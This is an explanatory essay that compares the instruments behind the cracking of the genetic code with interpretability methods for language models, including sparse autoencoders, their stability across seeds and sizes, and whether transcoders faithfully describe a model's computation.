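The binding assay produced both false negatives and false positives. In his lecture, Crick counted a result only if the triplet raised binding to at least three times the background. By that standard, the assay failed to assign just under a quarter of the 64 triplets. One of its positive results, that UGU made valine's transfer RNA bind, was almost certainly false.

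Crick noticed a pattern in many of the weaker false signals. A transfer RNA sometimes responded slightly to a triplet ending in the two letters that begin its own codons, as if the ribosome had read the pair out of step. The same misreading would explain the UGU result, because UGU ends in GU and all four valine codons begin with GU.

"Direct" is a slightly misleading word for these measurements. The binding assay was still very useful, because a strong, unambiguous signal was usually right and the experimenters learned to treat a missing signal as inconclusive. In the poly-A experiments, by contrast, they could not tell a failed measurement from a real absence of protein.

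### How anyone knew there were 64 entries

Counting gives a lower limit on codon length, because there are too few pairs of letters to encode 20 amino acids. It does not rule out four-letter codons, which would make a table of 256 entries, or codons of varying length. It also leaves open whether codons overlap and how many of them mean anything.

The theorists of the 1950s tried to settle these points by argument. In Gamow's scheme, neighbouring codons overlapped, so each letter belonged to more than one codon, and changing one letter should often change two or more adjacent amino acids. But the mutant proteins that biologists examined, including abnormal human haemoglobins and proteins from tobacco mosaic virus mutants, typically had only one changed amino acid.

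Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) made a more elegant proposal in *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the RNA Tie Club. They asked how a cell could find where each codon starts when the RNA has no punctuation. Their answer was a code in which any triplet straddling two adjacent codons is meaningless, so only the correct grouping makes sense.

The number 20 follows from this rule in a few steps:

- UUU cannot be a codon, because UUUUUU contains UUU in the wrong positions as well as the right ones. The same goes for AAA, CCC and GGG, which leaves 60 triplets.
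- The 60 fall into 20 groups of three, where each group contains the rotations of one triplet, such as ACG, CGA and GAC.
- Only one triplet from each group can be a codon. If ACG is one, then ACGACG contains CGA and GAC across the boundary, so neither of those can be.

A comma-free code can therefore use at most 20 codons, exactly the number of amino acids. But the poly-U experiment produced protein from UUU, a codon that the theory forbids. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* points out that none of the possible comma-free codes is the real one.

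Another group of theories held that a triplet and its complement on the opposite DNA strand must stand for the same amino acid, or that one of the two must be meaningless. The findings that UUU stands for phenylalanine and AAA for lysine ruled out all of these theories, because the two triplets are complementary.

The theorists had a finite problem but little else to work with. Theory had one striking success, Crick's adaptor hypothesis, but *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) treats it as an exception, since most hypotheses about complex biological systems have failed to predict how those systems work.

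#### The frameshift experiment

The first real evidence for codon length came from genetics. In 1961 Crick, Leslie Barnett, Sydney Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin studied a gene called rIIB in a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus can grow on one strain of the bacterium only if this gene works, so they could test the gene by checking whether the virus grew. They used proflavin, a dye-like chemical that they believed adds or removes letters of DNA.

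Suppose the cell reads a gene in threes from a fixed starting point. Adding one letter X shifts everything after it, and adding three puts the later part back in step:

| Change | How the cell reads it |
|---|---|
| None | ABC ABC ABC ABC |
| One letter added | ABC XAB CAB CAB C |
| Three letters added | ABC XAB XCA BXC ABC |

The group sorted their mutations into a plus class and a minus class. Combining a plus with a minus often restored the gene's function, while combining two of the same class did not. Combining three of the same class could restore it, as expected for a triplet code. The method depended on the first part of rIIB tolerating a short stretch of wrong amino acids.

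Codons do have three letters, but one of the best-known pieces of evidence for this was weaker than it looked. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, revisits the mutant sequences that Larry Gold and colleagues published in 1987. One triple mutant combined three "minus" mutations, FC1, FC21 and FC23. FC21 and FC23 each remove one letter, but FC1 adds two. The net change is zero, which would restore the reading frame whether codons had three, four or five letters.

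Losick finds the missing proof in one of the double mutants. FC1 adds two letters and FC38 adds one, and the virus with both could grow. Its gene was therefore three letters longer and still readable, which fits a triplet code, not a code of four or five letters. Crick's group included this combination in their paper, but nobody could know its significance before DNA sequencing. Brenner later described the argument as a "house of cards" in which every part depended on the others.

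In his Nobel lecture, Crick added that a gene with six plus mutations worked, while genes with four or five did not, which further supported triplets. But the genetic experiments could not exclude codons of six or nine letters, and six-letter codons would mean a table of 4,096 entries instead of 64. Direct biochemical evidence for triplets came only with the binding assay and Khorana's repeating polymers. By then, biochemists had already proposed compositions for about 50 codons on the well-supported but unproven assumption that each had three letters.

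The guess was still useful. In interviews published in the Office of NIH History's *Translating the Code of Life*, Nirenberg recalls that an RNA made of U and G unexpectedly led the extract to incorporate methionine. Two letters can form only eight triplets, and the group had already assigned all eight to other amino acids. Matthaei spent about a month checking the radioactive amino acids for contamination and found none. The group reported the result without explaining it. The likely explanation is that GUG, one of the eight, can also act as a start codon, in which case it brings in methionine. Without a fixed number of triplets, the extra amino acid would have seemed much less strange.

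### What replication added

The first replication was fast because a rival laboratory, Ochoa's, already had a stock of random RNAs. Ochoa had shared a Nobel Prize in 1959 for work that included the enzyme for making them. When Nirenberg gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Peter Lengyel, from Ochoa's group, came up to the podium and told the audience that the group had used mixed RNAs to get other amino acids into protein. Nirenberg had just spent two weeks on a different question. He flew home depressed, and that weekend he and his colleague Robert Martin started making random RNAs of their own.

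Nirenberg visited Ochoa hoping to divide up the work, but no collaboration came of it. The two groups published rival papers until Ochoa dropped out in 1964.

This competition gave biochemists good reason to believe that synthetic RNA worked. It could not show the order of the letters in a codon, because both groups used random copolymers. The poly-A failures are more worrying, because two laboratories independently got the same negative result and both were wrong for the same reason.

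Khorana's group made its triplets by chemical synthesis and also had the repeating polymers. Its replication came late, but because it used a different method, it could be worth more than an earlier one by the same method. Nirenberg underrated this work. He says in the interviews that Khorana came in "very late in the game", and he notes in his memoir that his own group had already published 54 of the 64 codons. Those 54 included some weak results, and the binding assay could not establish some codons, such as CUC, without evidence from the polymers.

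Crick (1965) told the organisers of an information exchange group on the genetic code that "no one person has enough certain data to establish the code by himself". He had been collecting everyone's results into a private draft of the code table, and proposed that the researchers publish a joint version.

### What the list of four leaves out

#### A lucky recipe

Poly-U has no start codon, so it worked only because the extracts had too much magnesium. Khorana gives the usual concentration in the coding experiments as 10 to 15 millimolar, compared with the 4 or 5 millimolar at which ribosomes need a start signal. Nobody knew about start signals in 1961. An experimenter who had imitated the conditions in a living cell more closely might have added poly-U, seen no protein and concluded that synthetic RNA does not work.

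The high magnesium that made the experiments possible also made their results less clear, because it makes ribosomes misread codons. The small leucine signal from poly-U worried Crick in 1962 because it could mean that some triplets are ambiguous.

#### Checks from living things

Mutant proteins provided evidence that did not depend on extracts. Most mutations change a single letter of DNA, so if the table is right, the old amino acid and the new one should have codons that differ in one letter. In his lecture, Crick applied this test to 36 abnormal human haemoglobins, and all 36 passed. He estimated that about half would have passed if the amino acid changes were random.

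The mutants of tobacco mosaic virus gave a sharper test, because many were made with nitrous acid. Chemists knew that this acid turns C into U and makes A behave like G. The table therefore predicts which amino acids can replace which others, and in which direction. All but one of the nitrous acid mutants fitted these predictions.

These checks could find mistakes in other people's data. One report had described an abnormal haemoglobin in which aspartic acid replaced lysine. Lysine's codons are AAA and AAG, and aspartic acid's are GAU and GAC, so this would need two letter changes. A change to glutamic acid, GAA or GAG, needs only one. Crick wrote in his 1965 letter that a researcher had rechecked the protein because of the draft table and found glutamic acid.

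The best check was a prediction from the frameshift theory. George Streisinger and his colleagues took a virus with two mutations, one that seemed to remove a letter and another that seemed to add one a little further on. They compared the amino acids in its lysozyme, an enzyme, with those in the normal version. The two proteins differed only within a stretch of five amino acids:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
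|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AGU serine | CCA proline | UCA serine | CUU leucine | AAU asparagine |
| Double mutant | GUC valine | CAU histidine | CAC histidine | UUA leucine | AUG methionine |

Deleting the first A in the top row and adding a G at the end gives the bottom row exactly. Crick reports that no other solution fitted the code, and that none worked if the ribosome read in the opposite direction. The result also supported UUA as a codon for leucine, which had been in doubt.

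#### One code for nearly everything

These checks would have been useless if each species had its own code, because the table came mainly from *E. coli*. The code happened to be nearly universal, which also made replication easier, since two laboratories could get comparable answers from different organisms. Nirenberg was deeply moved that a squirrel and the tree it sat in used the same instructions, while his colleague Thomas Caskey was disappointed because he had hoped for differences.

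Since 1979 biologists have found variants of the standard genetic code. In human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy and have their own small set of genes, UGA stands for tryptophan instead of stop, and AUA for methionine instead of isoleucine. Some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, read UAA and UAG as glutamine. Each variant changes only a few entries, so biologists can describe it as an amendment to the standard table. But the table holds only for most living things, so it has to be checked in each new system.

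### Was the problem just unusually easy?

The code may well have been solved quickly because it is simple, in which case the four features deserve less credit. A codon means nearly the same thing regardless of where it appears or which codons surround it. That is why an experiment on poly-U, which no cell makes as a message, could reveal what UUU means inside a real gene. If the meaning of UUU had depended on the hundred letters around it, the same experiment would have given an equally clear answer that was useless for other sequences. Crick attributed much of molecular biology's early success to the fairly simple general plan of the large molecules.

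The problem looked hard in advance. When Nirenberg described his plan to study protein synthesis in extracts, the biochemist Bruce Ames called it "suicidal". Wilkins, in *Why is the genetic code the way it is?*, recalls that many molecular biologists saw the code as the crucial problem in biology, and that progress was much faster than they had expected. After poly-U, people became too optimistic. The New York Times suggested in 1961 that biologists would crack the code by the end of the year, but it took about five years.

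Biologists could complete the table mostly because the code is small, regular and nearly independent of context, and no instrument could have supplied those properties. Synthetic RNA was a large part of why they finished by 1966. Crick pointed out that anyone who could compare a long stretch of RNA with its protein could easily deduce the code, but nobody could yet read long sequences. DNA sequencing arrived more than a decade after the frameshift experiment. Without synthetic RNA, biologists would probably have found the same table in the late 1970s.

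Later events also support the objection. According to Wilkins, some leading biologists expected that only details remained to be worked out in the rest of biology. But in 1966 Crick called the control of genes the major unsolved problem. He asked what marks the beginning and end of a gene, and what sets the rate at which it acts. The same community had the same tools but produced no comparable table for gene control, because a gene's activity depends on many signals at once.

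The table does not explain protein folding either. It gives the order of the amino acids but not the shape the chain takes. Half a century later, the first program to predict most of these shapes accurately was a neural network that did not use anything like a codon table. The table also does not explain its own arrangement. Chemistry World describes recent work linking a codon's first letter to the way early cells made the amino acid, and its second letter to how strongly the amino acid repels water, but the origin of the code is still an open question.

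### Four tests for any instrument

The history suggests a stricter version of each feature:

1. **Defined inputs.** Does the experimenter know the part of the input that the answer depends on, and can they change that part alone? A chosen triplet passes. A random copolymer passes for composition and fails for letter order.
2. **Direct readouts.** How often does the measurement miss something real, and how often does it give a signal for something that isn't there? Finding out takes cases whose answer is already known from other evidence. The acid wash had no such check for chains of lysine.
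3. **A finite answer table.** Can someone write the list of questions without using the instrument, and would they notice a blank or a surplus answer? The list may be provisional, as the 64 triplets were in 1961, provided that later evidence can confirm or change its length.
4. **Replication.** Does another group get the same answer when it starts from scratch, and does a different kind of instrument agree? These need separate marks, because two laboratories with the same method can share a mistake, as they did with poly-A.

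## Do sparse dictionaries find the same features each time?

Sparse dictionaries find only some of the same features each time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a language model's activations. When researchers have trained pairs of SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the share of features found by both has ranged from under 2% to 94%, depending on the kind of SAE, its size and how strict the comparison is. The shared features tend to be the ones that matter most for reconstructing the activations.

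This evidence is mainly about replication in its easiest form, where the model, data and method all stay the same. The way researchers name features also helps show how direct the readout is, and the effect of dictionary size helps show whether there is a finite list of features to find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation h from one place in a model. Its encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score, by multiplying h by a matrix and adding a constant for each feature. A selection rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results to make a copy of the activation:

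z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is the selection rule, z is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the copy. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries, but often only a few dozen are active on a given token.

There are several selection rules in common use:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
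- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to zero.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form, which has two main terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the copy. S(z) penalizes using too many features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In ReLU SAEs, S(z) is the sum of the feature strengths. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because k already limits how many features can be active.

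The toy features from earlier have the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. If the encoder only takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, the English recipe, whose activation is (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6 for French, 0.8 for dogs and 1 for cooking.

ReLU keeps all three scores, so the copy is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice as large as it should be. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the cooking score and copies the activation exactly. JumpReLU does the same if every threshold is 0.9.

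A ReLU SAE has to learn a better encoder, and the penalty influences which one it learns. With λ = 0.2, reconstructing the recipe exactly from cooking alone gives a loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and reconstructing it from French and dogs gives 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.28, so training favours cooking. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the feature. If cooking has strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + 0.2s, which is lowest at s = 0.9 instead of 1.

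TopK can go wrong in a different way. The French text with a passing reference to a dog had the activation (2, 0.5), which scores 2 for French, 0.5 for dogs and 1.6 for cooking. With k = 2, TopK keeps French and cooking and drops dogs, although the text has nothing to do with cooking. Training can make such mistakes rarer, but an encoder that does a single multiplication cannot always avoid them.

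### Where the labels come from

An SAE outputs a list of numbered features and their strengths, with no names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model read the texts and write the description.

Researchers then have a language model test the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. In detection, the model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and researchers compare the predictions with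 the real values.

A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, not that the network uses the feature for anything related to the label. The label may also depend on which texts the researchers collected. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who studied BERT, an older language model. Three collections of text led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of a single entry of its activations. People found a pattern in the top texts for 80% of the entries they examined and 82% of directions chosen at random, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

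So a label is an interpretation, not a direct readout. In the binding assay, the experimenters chose which amino acid to make radioactive, so they knew in advance what a high count would mean. With an SAE, researchers get the measurement first and then have to decide what it measures.

### Different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the two runs differed only in their random seeds.

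Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE might correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

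A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, that is much closer than chance, because two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical similarity of about 0.03.

The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

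An unmatched feature can still be meaningful, although many have poor labels, and features that turn up in more SAEs have better labels on average. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to single characters or short groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had only the other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that a feature for country names existed.

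#### Ninety-six dictionaries

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a feature in one has a match in the other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to estimate how often each feature reappears. Each SAE had 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

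On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features were close to one extreme or the other. In this setup, about 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

This is much better than 42%, but the two figures measure different things. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree. The two studies also used different models, types of activation and dictionary sizes. The pairing method probably doesn't explain the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with one-to-one pairing.

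To find out how much the unstable features matter, the researchers removed some features from the SAE's copy of the activation. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing stable features still damaged the copy much more, and it harmed GPT-2's predictions much more when the damaged copy replaced the real activation.

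The labels for stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. So the features that change from seed to seed mostly capture fine details of spelling and punctuation. This is less of a problem for someone who wants a rough account of what a layer represents than for someone looking for a rare feature.

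The unstable features also occupy much the same region of activation space each time. If 20 of a model's features all lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe every point in that plane. Two training runs can therefore find the same plane but different directions within it, and copy the activations equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

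The choice of selection rule makes a large difference. These are some of the results for GPT-2 at a similar number of active features:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructs activations least accurately. More training improves repeatability only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

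The highest overlap also comes from small SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two with 3,072 features each and found that 94% of the features in one had a similar decoder direction in the other. All these models are tiny by current standards. Paulo and Belrose found the lowest overlap in their largest model, which also had the largest dictionary, so the GPT-2 results may overstate the overlap for today's models.

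Agreement between seeds also doesn't rule out errors caused by the loss. Ninety-six SAEs trained with the same loss can all have the same error, much as two laboratories made the same mistake about poly-A.

### Different dictionary sizes

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. If SAEs were finding a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should contain all the features in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed.

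Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared SAEs of neighbouring sizes by adding features from the larger one to the smaller one. Adding a feature with no similar direction in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, because the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding a feature with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

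Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Reconstructions were still improving at 98,304 features, so there was no sign of a size at which a dictionary would be complete.

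Some of the remaining features split into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, another to digits and the third to encoded text.

Other features merged instead of splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with just one.

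Combining two features into one can lower the loss even if the network handles them separately. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them makes the same copy with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. As a check, they gave a language model the parts' labels and asked it to choose the right feature from five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and nobody has shown that GPT-2 builds the Einstein feature from these parts.

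Splitting can also happen when the true features have no smaller parts. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consisted of two round clouds of points, so there were two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 features chosen at random had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

A related problem is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already represents the same information. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short", which activated a separate feature instead. Removing that separate feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. Someone who read only the texts that activated the S feature most strongly would have thought it was reliable.

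The answer table for the genetic code had 64 triplets whatever method Nirenberg or Khorana used, but the designer of an SAE chooses its number of features. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But in an SAE that applies the TopK rule across a batch of tokens, only 2% of features strictly matched the larger run at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. In a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens, a feature for medical topics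 was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a scientific claim depends on individual features.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. The randomized models could not predict text, but in many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for their SAE features scored about as well as those for the trained models.

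The likely explanation is that a random network still gives the word "dog" the same starting activation every time, and later layers preserve much of that pattern. An SAE can then find a feature for "dog", and the label "the word dog" is accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those features represent something more abstract. They claim only that good average label scores are not enough to show that SAEs have succeeded, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

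Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Labels could still get high detection scores, but the stable features largely disappeared. Checking whether features reappear across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that label scores miss. The type of data also matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

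In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In some versions the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a little. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether a single feature can identify a given concept.

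These results are a serious problem for the scores, but less clearly one for SAEs themselves. The rest of each SAE could still learn, so the SAEs used for comparison weren't completely random. Shi and colleagues also point to a test on a specific mechanism in GPT-2, where SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones.

### Can researchers make the answer unique?

A method is identifiable if enough data would lead every training run to the same answer. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define this precisely for SAEs. Two independent runs must end with nearly the same dictionary and give nearly the same feature strengths for each activation. Differences in the order or sign of the features don't count.

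The requirement about strengths is necessary because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still assign different feature strengths to the same input. In the toy case with k = 2, one SAE could represent the recipe as cooking and another, with identical directions, as French plus dogs, and both copies would be perfect. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen with some dictionaries however good the copies are.

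They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if their copies are close to exact, features that occur together have directions nearly at right angles to one another, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. For example, two features that always occur together can't be separated using the data.

To get closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for overlapping directions, and replaced the single multiplication in the encoder with five rounds of correction. They then trained SAEs with different seeds and measured how far the sets of active features agreed, dividing the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either:

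| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 11% | 40% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 49% | 63% |
| Overlap penalty added | 49% | 53% |
| Five-round encoder added | 99.7% | 38% |

On artificial data with independently chosen features, the full method was almost perfectly repeatable. On a real language model, it was slightly less repeatable than the ordinary SAE, even though it reproduced the activations most accurately. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training doesn't find the best solution. The problem may instead be that real activations don't fit the method's assumptions, since none of the SAEs came close to reproducing them exactly. Allowing negative strengths did help on real activations, so it is the more practical result for now.

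*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tried a simpler change, adding a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds. Without the penalty, the SAEs shared under 2% of their features by the strict test Paulo and Belrose used. With it, they shared about 35% of the features that survived.

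The 35% covers only the features that survived, and about 90% did not. In one configuration, the number of features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. By a rough calculation, 35% of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, compared with fewer than 330 before, so the number rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and they did not compare their result with an ordinary SAE of that size. Of the 300 surviving features they sampled, 115 did not receive a valid label.

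Gerasimov and colleagues instead used the differences between runs. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable again during that training, which suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruct the activations.

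## Do transcoders describe the model's own computation?

Transcoders only partly describe the model's own computation. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer, and good ones reproduce most of the layer's output. But a transcoder can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the layer's, and this has happened in toy models whose true mechanism is known. In real models, the transcoder features that best match the layer's workings are mostly copies of single neurons.

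### From copying activations to copying computation

An SAE copies an activation, so it can suggest which features are present at one point in a model but not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write a transcoder for layer ℓ as

z_ℓ = σ(W_enc h_ℓ + b_enc)

m̂_ℓ = W_dec z_ℓ + b_dec

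The symbols have the same meanings as for an SAE, except that h_ℓ is the input to the MLP and m̂_ℓ is the predicted output. Training compares m̂_ℓ with the MLP's real output instead of with h_ℓ.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how features affect each other. An MLP combines its inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of one SAE feature on another across an MLP depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder feature adds a fixed direction to the output, multiplied by the feature's strength. If attention is held fixed, the feature's direct effect on a later feature is its strength times a constant.

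Transcoders trained separately for each layer often find much the same feature in several layers in a row. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids some of this repetition by letting a feature contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and all later ones:

m̂_ℓ′ = Σ_{ℓ ≤ ℓ′} W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ′} z_ℓ + b_dec^{ℓ′}

For example, the prediction for layer 3 adds up contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3, each with its own decoder matrix.

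Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on two Anthropic models. Their loss adds the squared errors for all layers to a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_i‖ a_i)

Here a_i is the strength of feature i, and ‖W_i‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

### The replacement model

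Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by swapping the output of every MLP in an 18-layer research model for the prediction of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because each layer of the replacement receives activations that earlier layers have distorted. So 50% is a good result for such a drastic substitution, but it leaves a lot of the model's behaviour unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50% as the match rate for CLTs.

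How often a replacement model agrees with the original depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-weight model, tested on prompts from the task under study. Even quite different models agree on many tokens of ordinary text. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a reasoning model and a base model without its reasoning training had the same top prediction about 61% of the time.

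For a single prompt, researchers can make the CLT-based model's outputs match the original's exactly by adding back whatever the CLT missed and freezing the attention patterns. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the mechanisms agree. A better test is to change the same activation in both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they matched the original's outputs better.

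### Right output, wrong mechanism

An SAE with readable features that reconstruct an activation well is at least a valid description of what the activation contains. A transcoder also describes how a layer computes its output, and this description can be false even when the transcoder matches the output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which different methods can do with the same result. Having to match every layer's output limits how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's, but Olah shows that the two can differ even within one layer. He describes the work as very preliminary.

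The toy model takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It does this with two units for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the right features, which are, for each number, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The toy model handles p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

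p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature responds to p and outputs the correct answer, p. The real mechanism would need three active features for this input, so memorizing p reduces the sparsity penalty. The transcoder also adjusted its three ordinary features to be inactive on p. Memorization depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

A small change to the input shows the difference. With λ = 1 and b = 2, lowering the first number in p from 1 to 0.9 makes the toy model's output begin (0.9, 1, 1). The memorized feature has strength 0.9 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.9, so on its own it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore wrongly implies that the first input affects all three outputs.

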